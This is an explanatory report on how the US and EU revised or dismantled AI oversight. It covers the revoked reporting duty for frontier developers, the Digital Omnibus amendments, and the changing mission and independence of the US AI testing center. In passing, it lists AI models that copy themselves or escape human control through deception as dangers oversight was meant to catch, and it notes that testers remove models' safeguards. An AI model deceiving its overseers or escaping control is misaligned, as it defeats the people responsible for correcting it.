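# How governments revise or dismantle AI oversight and safety review

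## What AI oversight consists of and what counts as a rollback

AI oversight is the work governments do to find out what AI systems can do, set conditions on how companies and agencies build and use them, and act when something goes wrong. An oversight mechanism is any standing arrangement for that work, such as a reporting duty, a testing center or a fine. Most mechanisms aimed at AI are recent. President Biden issued an executive order in October 2023 directing US federal agencies to work on AI, and the European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) counts one US state law on AI in 2016 and more than 131 by 2024.

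Since January 2025, governments have rolled back much of this oversight. The Trump administration began dismantling Biden's AI policies, which it described as barriers to innovation, and proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Congress rejected. The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026, days before the Act's first high-risk rules were due to apply. Some of these changes removed a protection outright, while others moved it elsewhere or weakened it, so distinguishing them requires some vocabulary.

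### What the mechanisms do

Policy scholars often sort government tools by type. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), an article on the balance of power around AI, cites one such scheme, which includes taxes, subsidies, bans, disclosure rules, liability and oversight bodies. Sorting tools by function is more useful for studying rollbacks, because a government can remove one of a tool's functions while keeping the tool and its name.

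Some mechanisms give the government information. Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers of the largest models to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs and safety tests. Others inform the public. US federal agencies publish an inventory of their own AI uses, and *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) cites 3,611 entries in the 2025 edition. Agencies had marked 445 of them "high-impact", the government's label for uses that need minimum safeguards. A report that goes only to an official lets that official act, but a journalist or an injured person can't use it.

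Duties apply whether or not anyone is checking. The original Article 4 of the AI Act required every organization that supplied or used an AI system to ensure that its staff understood the technology well enough. A stopping point blocks release or use until some condition is met. The Act requires a company to complete a conformity assessment, a documented check against the legal requirements, before it can sell a high-risk system in the EU. High-risk systems are those intended for a listed sensitive area, such as hiring or credit, or built into a regulated product. Sanctions and remedies apply after the fact. The Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for the practices it bans outright.

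These functions depend on one another. A regulator cannot fine a company for a breach it never hears about, and a power to block a release is of little use if nobody has tested the model. Removing a reporting duty can therefore make a penalty ineffective even if the penalty remains in law.

### Legal forms and how each one ends

How easily a government can undo an oversight mechanism depends largely on the mechanism's legal form. The Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump “Undo”?, & More from CRS* made this point before Donald Trump's first term, drawing on congressional research. A voluntary agreement between a company and a government is the easiest to undo, because either side can stop cooperating and no public procedure applies.

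Guidance, meaning an agency's written advice on how it interprets the law or what it expects, is not much harder to undo. US law exempts it from the public consultation required for binding rules, so an agency can usually withdraw it as easily as it issued it. Practice is similar elsewhere. The British government published a framework for civil servants' use of generative AI in January 2024 and withdrew it in February 2025 in favor of an "AI Playbook", as *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) records.

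An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It has the force of law if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated. A later president can still revoke it with a signature (Richards 2021, *Executive Orders*). The president need not consult anyone or give reasons, because the Supreme Court has held that the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute on how agencies make decisions, does not directly apply to the president's own actions. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* gives an example from labor policy. The first President Bush ordered federal contractors to tell employees that they did not have to join a union, and Clinton, the second Bush and Obama each reversed the policy within about a month of taking office. However, revoking an order does not cancel regulations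 that agencies have already issued under it.

In the United States, a regulation is a binding rule that an agency makes under authority from Congress. *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021) describes the usual procedure. The agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, answers the significant ones and issues a final rule, which normally takes effect at least 30 days later. To repeal the rule, the agency generally has to repeat these steps. Courts mostly treat suspending a published rule's effective date as amending the rule, so a delay usually requires the same steps. An agency can withdraw a final rule without these steps before it appears in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, and it can skip public consultation if it shows "good cause". Congress can also overturn a rule through a fast-track vote.

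The agency must also explain its decision. The leading case on that duty concerns seatbelts. In 1977 the US Transportation Department told carmakers to fit passive restraints, meaning airbags or automatic belts, beginning with large cars in the 1982 model year. Its safety agency, NHTSA, estimated that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. In 1981, under a new administration, NHTSA rescinded the requirement. It had expected airbags in 60% of new cars, but manufacturers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99%, and drivers could permanently detach most of those belts. The agency said it could no longer predict a real rise in seatbelt use, and the benefits might not justify a cost of about $1 billion.

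Insurers sued and won in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983). Justice White wrote that revoking a rule gets the same scrutiny as adopting one, and that an agency that changes course must give "a reasoned analysis for the change". All nine justices faulted NHTSA for not considering an airbag requirement, but four dissented from White's further finding that the agency had dismissed detachable belts too quickly. Justice Rehnquist, writing for the four, thought a change of administration was a reasonable basis for reappraising a rule. As McKarcher (2008) points out in *Restoring Reason*, the majority did not adopt that position.

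An agency can still satisfy the test. According to Bowers and Sheffner's summary of later cases, it must show that the new policy fits the statute, that there are good reasons for it, and that the agency believes it is better than the old one. The agency must also address contrary factual findings and the interests of people who relied on the old rule. So *State Farm* mainly prevents quick or unexplained repeals. It also protects only regulations, and little American AI oversight was ever established by regulation.

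A statute is the hardest form to undo, since only another statute can repeal it. In the United States, that requires both houses of Congress and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. EU "regulations", including the AI Act, are also statutes in this sense. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act. The European Commission had to propose the amendment, and both the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, had to agree to it.

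Even a statute can be weakened without a vote. Pollex and Lenschow (2019), in *Many faces of dismantling*, argue from EU environmental policy that non-legislative acts can change a law's impact after adoption, and that they draw less attention. The Digital Omnibus allows for such acts by empowering the Commission to limit some AI Act requirements for products whose own safety law protects people equally well, provided the level of protection does not fall. In the United States, a president can change a law's impact through budgets and appointments. The president gained more control over appointments in June 2026, when, as Caputo describes, the Supreme Court ended Congress's power to shield the heads of expert agencies from dismissal in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The president now has much more say over who enforces a law entrusted to an independent commission.

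### Four strategies of dismantling

Political scientists studied cuts to public policy, mainly in welfare and environmental law, long before AI became a policy issue. The standard work is *Dismantling Public Policy* (2012), edited by Bauer, Jordan, Green-Pedersen and Héritier. Its framework classifies cuts by whether politicians actively decide to make them and whether they want anyone to notice. *Policy dismantling at EU level* (Gravey and Jordan, 2020) describes the four resulting strategies.

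In active dismantling, politicians cut oversight openly and expect credit for it. President Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 on the day he returned to office is a clear example.

In symbolic action, leaders announce a cut by declaring an intention, commissioning a report or relabeling a policy, but leave the substance unchanged. The Commerce Department came close to this in June 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute (AISI) the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which continued testing models.

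Arena shifting moves a policy to another body or level of government, often out of public view. The Digital Omnibus did this when it removed AI in machinery from the AI Act's full high-risk regime. The EU's separate machinery law will now contain the main technical requirements, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

Dismantling by default happens without a decision, when politicians leave a policy as it is while conditions change and it protects less than it did. For instance, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. If the Commission left that threshold unchanged while developers learned to build equally capable models with less computation, dangerous models could fall below it.

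A symbolic gesture can be hard to tell from a serious attempt that failed. Gravey and Jordan place the two on a continuum according to the concrete steps taken. A report commissioned by one government is near the symbolic end, and a parliamentary vote is near the active end. By that measure, the moratorium on state AI laws was an active attempt that failed, since its backers took it to Congress. Gravey and Jordan also found that cuts to EU environmental law were much discussed between 1992 and 2016 but rarely made. Early attempts were largely symbolic, and the backers of later ones could not assemble the broad coalition that EU lawmaking requires. By contrast, the first substantial amendment to the AI Act entered into force less than two years after the Act itself.

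### Defining a rollback

Scholars of dismantling define their subject as "the cutting, diminution or removal of existing policy". This report uses a somewhat fuller definition for AI oversight: a rollback is a government decision, or a deliberate failure to act, that leaves an oversight mechanism with less legal force, coverage, information or capacity than before. Coverage is the range of systems and organizations the mechanism reaches, and capacity is the staff, money and powers to run it. Calling a change a rollback does not imply that it is wrong, since a government may have excellent reasons for it. The term applies to single mechanisms rather than whole laws. The Digital Omnibus, for example, postponed the high-risk duties but also banned AI systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent.

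A rule that a government repeals or postpones before it takes effect is a hard case for the definition, because the rule has not yet protected anyone. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the EU changes, argues along these lines that the amendment delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months for listed uses and 12 months for regulated products, but rolled back nothing already in force. In the seatbelt case, however, the Supreme Court held that rescinding a standard was "substantially different than a failure to act", even though NHTSA had done so ten months before the effective date, as Judge Mikva noted in the appeals court in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co*. Carmakers had by then spent years preparing to comply. Because an adopted rule with a set date already affects what companies do, repealing it is a rollback, though a lesser loss than the end of a working protection.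 Abandoning a bill falls outside the definition, because no mechanism exists yet.

A government can keep testing models but classify the test, as the United States has done with its test of models' cyber abilities. When oversight is sorted by function, this counts as a loss of public information, provided the public used to receive it, but not of government information, since officials know as much as before, perhaps more. The loss matters because, as Caputo argues, people cannot meaningfully review, contest or punish government action that they can neither understand nor trace to anyone. The secrecy may well be justified, since a published account of how well a model breaks into computers might help attackers, but the public has still lost information.

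The hardest case is a rule that a government narrows because it did not work. An example is the staff-training duty in Article 4 of the AI Act. Organizations once had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, but since the Digital Omnibus they have only had to take measures to support its development. European Union lawmakers explained that a stringent obligation did not suit every type of organization and burdened smaller firms in particular. Both points are reasonable, but the duty now has less legal force, because a company that runs one mediocre course might satisfy the new wording and would have struggled to satisfy the old. The duty had also applied since February 2025, so the claim that the amendment rolled back nothing in force is too generous.

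NHTSA, too, had argued that its rule would not work. White answered that changing circumstances are no more reason to presume repeal than "a revision in or even the extension of current regulation". If the agency expected drivers to detach their belts, it could have required belts that do not detach. A rule's failure can be a reason to revise it, and a government that repeals the rule instead should be able to explain why revision would not be enough.

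A change is better called a revision if every function of the mechanism is still served at least as well as before, even if the wording or the responsible body is different, or if the part removed served no function. Britain's replacement of one guidance document with another is a revision if the new document requires at least as much of officials. It is still unclear whether the machinery change qualifies. The commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* describes the protection as relocated, not dropped, because the Commission must write the AI Act's high-risk requirements into the machinery law. Whether that holds depends on how complete the Commission's text is and how soon it applies.

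### The position at the end of 2024

Just before the changes, most federal AI oversight in the United States took forms that a new administration could end without Congress. The EU had put nearly all of its AI oversight into one statute, much of which did not yet apply.

| Jurisdiction | Mechanism | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| US, federal | Reporting by developers of the largest models | Executive order |
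| US, federal | Safeguards for agencies' own use of AI | White House budget office memorandum (guidance) |
| US, federal | Public inventory of agencies' AI uses | Executive order, later statute |
| US, federal | AI Safety Institute (AISI) | Commerce Department decision |
| US, federal | AISI's testing of OpenAI and Anthropic models | Voluntary agreements |
| US, Colorado | Colorado AI Act | State statute |
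| EU | AI Act: bans, high-risk rules, duties for general-purpose models | EU regulation (statute) |
| EU | European AI Office | Commission decision |
| EU | AI Pact: early compliance by companies | Voluntary pledges |

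## Revoking the US reporting rule for the largest models

The federal reporting duty for developers of the largest AI models came from section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. President Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months later, before the Commerce Department had turned the duty into a regulation.

### What developers had to report

Section 4.2 of Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies, but did not bind the companies directly. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) described as a 73-year-old national security law. Presidents can use the act to make companies accept and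 prioritize federal contracts for national defense. They can also use it to demand information, as Section 4.2 did, including for studies of whether American industry can support the military.

The duty applied to "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The models also had to be good at seriously dangerous tasks, or easy to modify so that they were. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

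That description is hard to apply to a model nobody has tested, so until Commerce set more precise criteria, the order used the amount of computation instead. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Anyone who acquired, built or owned a large computing cluster, meaning a group of connected machines in one data center, also had to report its location and total computing power. This applied to clusters theoretically capable of 10^20 operations per second, with a network faster than 100 gigabits per second.

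Developers had to describe their current and planned training runs and how they protected those runs from intruders. They had to say who held the model's weights (its parameters, which anyone with a copy can use to run the model) and how they guarded the weights. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, which are structured attempts to expose a model's flaws or make it misbehave, and explain what they had done about any problems discovered.

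The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four listed dangers: biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

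This wording left a gap, because a company that had never tested whether its model could copy itself had no result to share. Section 4.2 served to inform the government and gave officials no power to stop a training run or block a release. The public learned little from it directly, because the Defense Production Act bars officials from publishing such reports unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defense.

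Commerce met the deadline, sending a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models.

### The proposal to make reporting regular

A single survey goes out of date as soon as a company starts another training run, so the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, best known for export controls, proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11, 2024.

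Under the proposal, a company would email the bureau each quarter if it was training a model above 10^26 operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do so within six months. The bureau would reply with questions on the subjects in section 4.2. The company would have 30 days to answer these and seven days to answer any further questions. After that, a company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row.

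The bureau also raised the network speed threshold for a large cluster to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that all the machines be in a single data center. It planned a separate survey for biological models.

Because the Defense Production Act concerns national defense, the bureau had to explain why it needed safety test results. It pointed out that makers of military equipment, intelligence devices and cybersecurity software were already building AI into their products. The government could not depend on a model that behaved unpredictably or that an enemy could manipulate. It also needed to know which models might help an adversary develop weapons, so it could prepare defenses.

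The bureau estimated that answering would take all companies combined 5,000 hours a year. It thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". The average would be 1,000 hours each for five companies, or about 333 hours each for 15, which is roughly eight weeks of work for one full-time employee. The bureau gave no breakdown of the total, and as the agency proposing the rule, it had an interest in a low figure.

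The public had until October 11, 2024, to comment on the proposal. That December, the Commerce Department listed it at the "final rule stage" in its regulatory agenda, a twice-yearly list of planned rules, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024). The department had not issued a final rule when Biden left office the next month.

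The proposal was still at the final rule stage in the Trump administration's spring 2025 agenda, which Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) covered that September, more than seven months after the revocation. An agenda entry doesn't commit an agency to act, however, and the Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal year 2026 does not include the rule among the bureau's most important planned actions. A 2026 summary of the agenda by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg does not list it as pending, completed or withdrawn, but the summary covers only rules that affect trade, so the omission doesn't show whether Commerce formally withdrew the proposal. Commerce appears never to have finalized it, in which case no company ever had to file a quarterly report.

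### Two orders in four days

On January 20, 2025, hours into his second term, Trump signed Executive Order 14148, which revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists Executive Order 14110, on AI, among them, along with orders on unrelated subjects such as COVID-19 vaccination and sanctions in the West Bank. Trump gave no reason specific to AI. He also told the heads of two White House policy councils to review what agencies had already done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate.

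Executive Order 14179, issued on January 23 and published in the Federal Register (2025), justified the revocation by describing existing AI policies as "barriers to American AI innovation". The order did not identify a project that the reporting duty had slowed or estimate what the duty had cost. It did not have to, because the *State Farm* test applies to agencies, not presidents.

Section 5 of the new order required Trump's advisers on science, AI and national security to review every policy, regulation and other action taken under the old one, Executive Order 14110, for anything that might obstruct the new policy of enhancing "America's global AI dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind the actions they identified, or propose doing so, as far as the law allowed. If an agency could not finish immediately, it had to grant every exemption that the existing rules permitted,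 which could leave a regulation with little effect while its repeal was pending. Trump also gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise its memoranda on federal agencies' own use of AI.

Critics of Biden's order also complained that he had bypassed Congress. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, noted that he had used "a Cold War–era law" to impose testing and reporting requirements on AI developers. Congress had passed that law in 1950 for national defense, and it had never voted to make software companies report safety tests.

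The law's wording partly counters this complaint. The law lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and it expressly mentions studies of industry's ability to support national defense. A one-time survey of AI companies fits that language fairly well. Permanent quarterly reporting is harder to describe as a study, and a model's ability to influence "real or virtual events" is only loosely connected to industrial capacity. Trump revoked the order before any court ruled on the question.

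The critics were right that Congress had not approved the reporting requirement, but that explains why it was easy to revoke more than why it had to be revoked. Biden created the requirement without a vote in Congress, and Trump revoked it the same way, though he could have asked Congress to enact or prohibit it.

### What ended and what survived

Trump's revocation immediately ended the instruction to Commerce to require reports, the definition of a dual-use foundation model, and the accompanying computation thresholds. The duty to share red-team results also ended because it depended on that instruction.

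The order's provisions on cloud computing relied instead on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president who has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat regulate certain dealings with foreigners. Biden used an emergency that President Obama had declared in 2015 over malicious cyber activity. He directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that might be useful for cyberattacks. The companies would also have to ensure that their foreign resellers checked customers' identities.

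The law requires presidents to keep Congress informed about their use of these powers, and on March 17, 2025, Trump reported the revocation to the Speaker of the House, adding that the 2015 emergency "remains in effect". The revocation ended Biden's instruction to require reports on AI training, but because the emergency continued, presidents kept the power to regulate foreign customers of American cloud companies and could use it to order those reports again without declaring a new emergency. Trump's own January 2021 order on foreign use of American cloud services, signed under the same emergency, was not among the 78 items he revoked.

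In December 2024, Commerce had listed a rule under this emergency as being at the final stage. Export Compliance Daily's highlights of the spring 2025 agenda don't include the rule. Cloud companies had probably never filed a report on foreign AI training under it, so the revocation removed a reporting duty that was still only planned.

Some of the work Biden had ordered was already complete. Companies had answered the January 2024 survey, and neither of Trump's orders required Commerce to discard the answers. But the answers described the companies' plans as of early 2024 and became less useful with each new model. Biden's order had also set many one-time tasks, such as a Treasury report on AI-related cybersecurity risks at financial institutions. Revocation could not undo finished work, although the section 5 review gave agencies a reason to withdraw documents they no longer supported.

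The underlying legal powers also survived, because they had never depended on the order. The Defense Production Act remained in force, and the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes its powers as current. Department of Commerce regulations still provide for surveys of defense-related industry. The government could therefore still demand the same information from AI developers, but officials were no longer instructed to do so.

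NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems, also remained in place. NIST had published it in January 2023, nine months before Biden's order, under a law that Congress passed in 2020. The revocation also did not close the testing center that Commerce had set up under Biden, which tested models by agreement with their developers.

### A model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations

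Suppose an American company finished training a general-purpose model in early January 2025 using 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the reporting threshold. A cluster exactly at the order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second would need about 35 days for this at its theoretical maximum speed. Real clusters run well below that, and at 40% of the maximum, the training would take about 87 days. A company that wanted to finish within three months would therefore probably have needed a cluster large enough to be reported too.

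| Subject | January 19, 2025 | January 21, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training run and its security | Report to Commerce | No duty |
| Possession and protection of the weights | Report to Commerce | No duty |
| Red-team tests | Share results and safety measures | No duty |
| Computing cluster | Owner reports location and capacity | No duty |
| Quarterly notice | No duty, because the rule was only a proposal | No duty |
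| Government permission to release | Not needed | Not needed |

The middle column shows what Biden had directed Commerce to require "on an ongoing basis". In practice, the company's obligation to report depended on a request from Commerce. If it had answered the survey a year earlier and heard nothing since, it could have argued that it owed no report on the new model until Commerce sent another. The proposed rule would have closed this gap by requiring the company to file a notice on January 15, five days before the revocation, covering its plans up to mid-July.

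Suppose that the company's testers found in February that the model could give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. Biden's order required Commerce to collect results like this. After the revocation, section 4.2 no longer required the company to report it. The company might still tell the government voluntarily, and Commerce could still use the Defense Production Act to demand the result, but officials would first have to suspect that such a result existed.

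### The AI Action Plan

Executive Order 14179 gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write a plan for AI policy. The White House published it in July 2025 as *America's AI Action Plan*. It recommends more than 90 federal actions under three headings: faster innovation, more data centers and energy to run them, and diplomacy and security abroad. The plan is not itself binding, and each agency needs its own legal authority to carry out the actions assigned to it.

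Much of the first part concerns deregulation. The plan calls for the White House to ask businesses and the public which federal rules hold AI back, and for the budget office to work with agencies to revise or repeal them. It also proposes that agencies consider a state's AI rules when they award certain federal funds. It calls for NIST to revise its risk framework to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The framework had survived the revocation of Biden's order, but NIST could still rewrite its own guidance.

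The plan still addresses the dangers that section 4.2 had covered. It recommends that the government work with developers to evaluate the most capable models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but it does not require developers to report. In June 2026, Trump set up a government review of certain models before their release, which is also voluntary, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains.

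The reporting duty for AI developers was easier to revoke because the Department of Commerce had never made it into a regulation. Revoking it took one line in a list of 78 revocations. Removing the AI Diffusion Rule, a regulation restricting exports of advanced AI chips, took much longer. The Biden administration had issued it in January 2025, shortly before leaving office. Commerce announced on May 13, 2025, that it was rescinding the rule, and it stopped enforcing it. More than a year later, the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. Commerce planned to remove it through a further rule, "Implementation of the AI Action Plan Through Export Controls".

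## Changing the mission and independence of government testing bodies

The Commerce Department's AI testing center outlasted Biden's executive order and was still testing models in late 2026, under its third name. By then the Trump administration had rewritten its tasks, reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on the models it tested, and begun to bring its officials into the White House. None of this required a vote in Congress or a new regulation, because no statute sets out what the center must do.

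### How the center tests models

The center began as the AI Safety Institute (AISI), part of NIST. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their new models before and after release. These agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). The center cannot require a developer to hand over a model or delay a release if a test goes badly.

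Testing continued after the center became CAISI in June 2025, and in May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed. A publicly available model will normally refuse to help with a cyberattack, so testing it mostly measures how well it refuses. Removing the safeguards lets the center test what the model could do for someone who got past them.

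In November 2024, AISI set up a taskforce with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security Departments and the National Institutes of Health to study what AI models could do in areas such as nuclear, chemical and biological security. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, more than 10 agencies had joined by May 2026. The number of developers and agencies the center worked with grew under Trump.

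NIST announced in May 2026 that the center had renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan, but did not specify which terms had changed. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* identifies the earlier agreements as the 2024 ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. Later in May, the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about the three new agreements without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

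### The center's tasks under three names

Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, set out AISI's goals in May 2024, and NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* summarizes them. In June 2025 her successor, Howard Lutnick, replaced them with six tasks, listed in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*.

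| Subject | AISI, May 2024 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall purpose | Advance the science of AI safety | Serve as industry's main contact in government for testing and research |
| Guidance | Develop and spread the practices of AI safety | Write guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry develop voluntary standards |
| Testing | Fill gaps in metrics and testing methods for frontier models | Evaluate abilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" |
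| Foreign models | Not among the stated goals | Look for security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, and track international competition |
| Work abroad | Build a network of safety institutes | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and ensure US dominance of AI standards |

The comparison is a little unfair to the later list, since Raimondo published broad goals and Lutnick published specific tasks. AISI, for instance, had already built a taskforce around national security testing before Lutnick listed it.

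The word "safety" appears in none of the six tasks, and "security" has replaced it in the task on guidelines. The two overlap, but safety also covers accidents and models that act against their developers' wishes without an attacker involved. Biden's reporting duty covered models that could copy themselves or deceive the people controlling them. Lutnick's examples of demonstrable risks are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The center may still study other dangers, but it no longer has a stated duty to do so.

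The most awkward addition to CAISI's mission is the task of resisting foreign regulation. Its officials have to test American models and also argue abroad that other governments should regulate those models less, and a worrying test result would make the second job harder. There is no public evidence that this conflict has changed a finding, but it gives outsiders a reason to doubt reassuring results, and a testing body is less useful when people doubt its results.

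Lutnick presented the change as an end to restrictions. He argued that officials had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation, and said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." But AISI's agreements and guidelines had always been voluntary, so the change altered the center's purpose without removing any binding restrictions.

The second renaming changed much less. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Within two weeks the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists the same six tasks as in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only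 other notable difference is that two references to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory now refer to NIST more generally.

### The halt to publication

In late 2024, AISI and its British counterpart published joint evaluations of two American models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which they had tested before release. CAISI published reports on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026.

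On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary review of frontier models before release and a classified test of their cyber abilities. A week later *The Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they implemented the order. CAISI was to continue testing and working with other agencies. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction, according to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The instruction came amid growing concern that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Asked about it, a White House spokeswoman said only that the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

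Some officials objected that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected publicly in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Budd (2026) supported the administration's efforts to protect critical infrastructure and wanted the National Security Agency and CAISI to work together. But he argued that published findings help other researchers and that the DeepSeek reports had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked the administration to allow publication "to the extent possible". The headline of the press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), left out that qualification.

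The center published again within weeks. In NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), released on July 17, it judged this Chinese model to be probably the most capable open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, at the time of the model's release. The model's overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier. Its safeguards allowed it to help build software that exploits security flaws, and they blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models used for comparison. The full 21-page report is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The center also published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with Britain of another Chinese model.

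The center also continued its work on methods. In November it asked for comments on NIST's draft guidance *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which covers how to measure "uplift", roughly how much a model improves what a person can do. NIST also lists new advice from the center on preparing for incidents while developers train and test models.

The US center for AI safety seems to have stopped publishing assessments of American models, but it has not stopped publishing altogether. The model assessments it is known to have published since June all concern Chinese systems. The Associated Press therefore overstated the matter in November when it reported, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that the center had "stopped publishing its research". The narrower change is probably more important. Americans can read their government's view of the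 safeguards on GLM-5.2, but they have no comparable report on the American models that far more of them use.

### Reporting to the White House

The center has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. Transformer linked the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since also served as the center's acting director.

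Around April, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center. In October, the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the two men. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions on AI, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

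On November 8, the Associated Press published a story in which two former government officials, speaking anonymously, said the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center, but sent a statement describing Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers.

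The center never had much legal independence. It belongs to a department whose secretary the president appoints and can dismiss, and a president could always have asked for its results. Its protections were mostly practical. Its scientists worked inside a measurement agency with a reputation for technical neutrality, and findings passed through several civil servants before reaching anyone with a political interest in them. An informal reporting line removes some of those steps and leaves little record of who asked for what. If a future report omits an inconvenient result, it may be impossible to tell whether a scientist or a political adviser removed it.

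A fair argument for moving CAISI's reporting line closer to the president's advisers is that it could make the center's testers harder to ignore. Their independence does little good if decision-makers don't consult them. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI appears to have tested one of them days earlier, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its abilities, but Transformer found that these evaluations had little influence on the outcome and that the president's chief of staff, the Treasury secretary and several business leaders had more. However, the administration could have gotten the same benefit without moving the reporting line by requiring decision-makers to read the center's assessments before they acted.

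### The UK institute

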